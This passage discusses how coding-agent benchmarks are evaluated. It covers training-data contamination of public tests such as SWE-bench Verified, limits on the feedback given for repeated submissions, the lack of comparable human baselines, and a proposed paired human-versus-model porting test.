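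Published tests can end up in the data that developers use to train models. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training. SWE-Clar's tests and reference programs are also public, which lets other researchers check them but will make high scores harder to interpret over time. Companies have an advantage because their own code and traffic have usually never been published. They can still leak answers by letting an agent submit repeatedly. To limit this, BackendForge's optional checking tool reports only whether the program passed and roughly where it failed.

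The hardest objection to answer is that hardly anyone measures human teams in the same way as agents. In SWE-Maintain, the developers' patches pass every test because Pan and colleagues discarded the sequences in which they didn't. The remaining patches are a good starting point for agents but don't show how often developers succeed. Orlanski and colleagues compared agents' code with 473 human projects and found the agents' code about twice as repetitive and tangled, but the human developers were doing different work. Patel and colleagues wanted to study how people cope with agent-written code but left it out because it would have required many developers.

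A small version of the paired test would be affordable. A few engineers could port the 40-function system under the same conditions as the model, with the same contracts and tests. If their functions also passed but their systems failed about as often as the model's, that would be evidence that the extra failures come from the difficulty of porting large programs rather than from the model.
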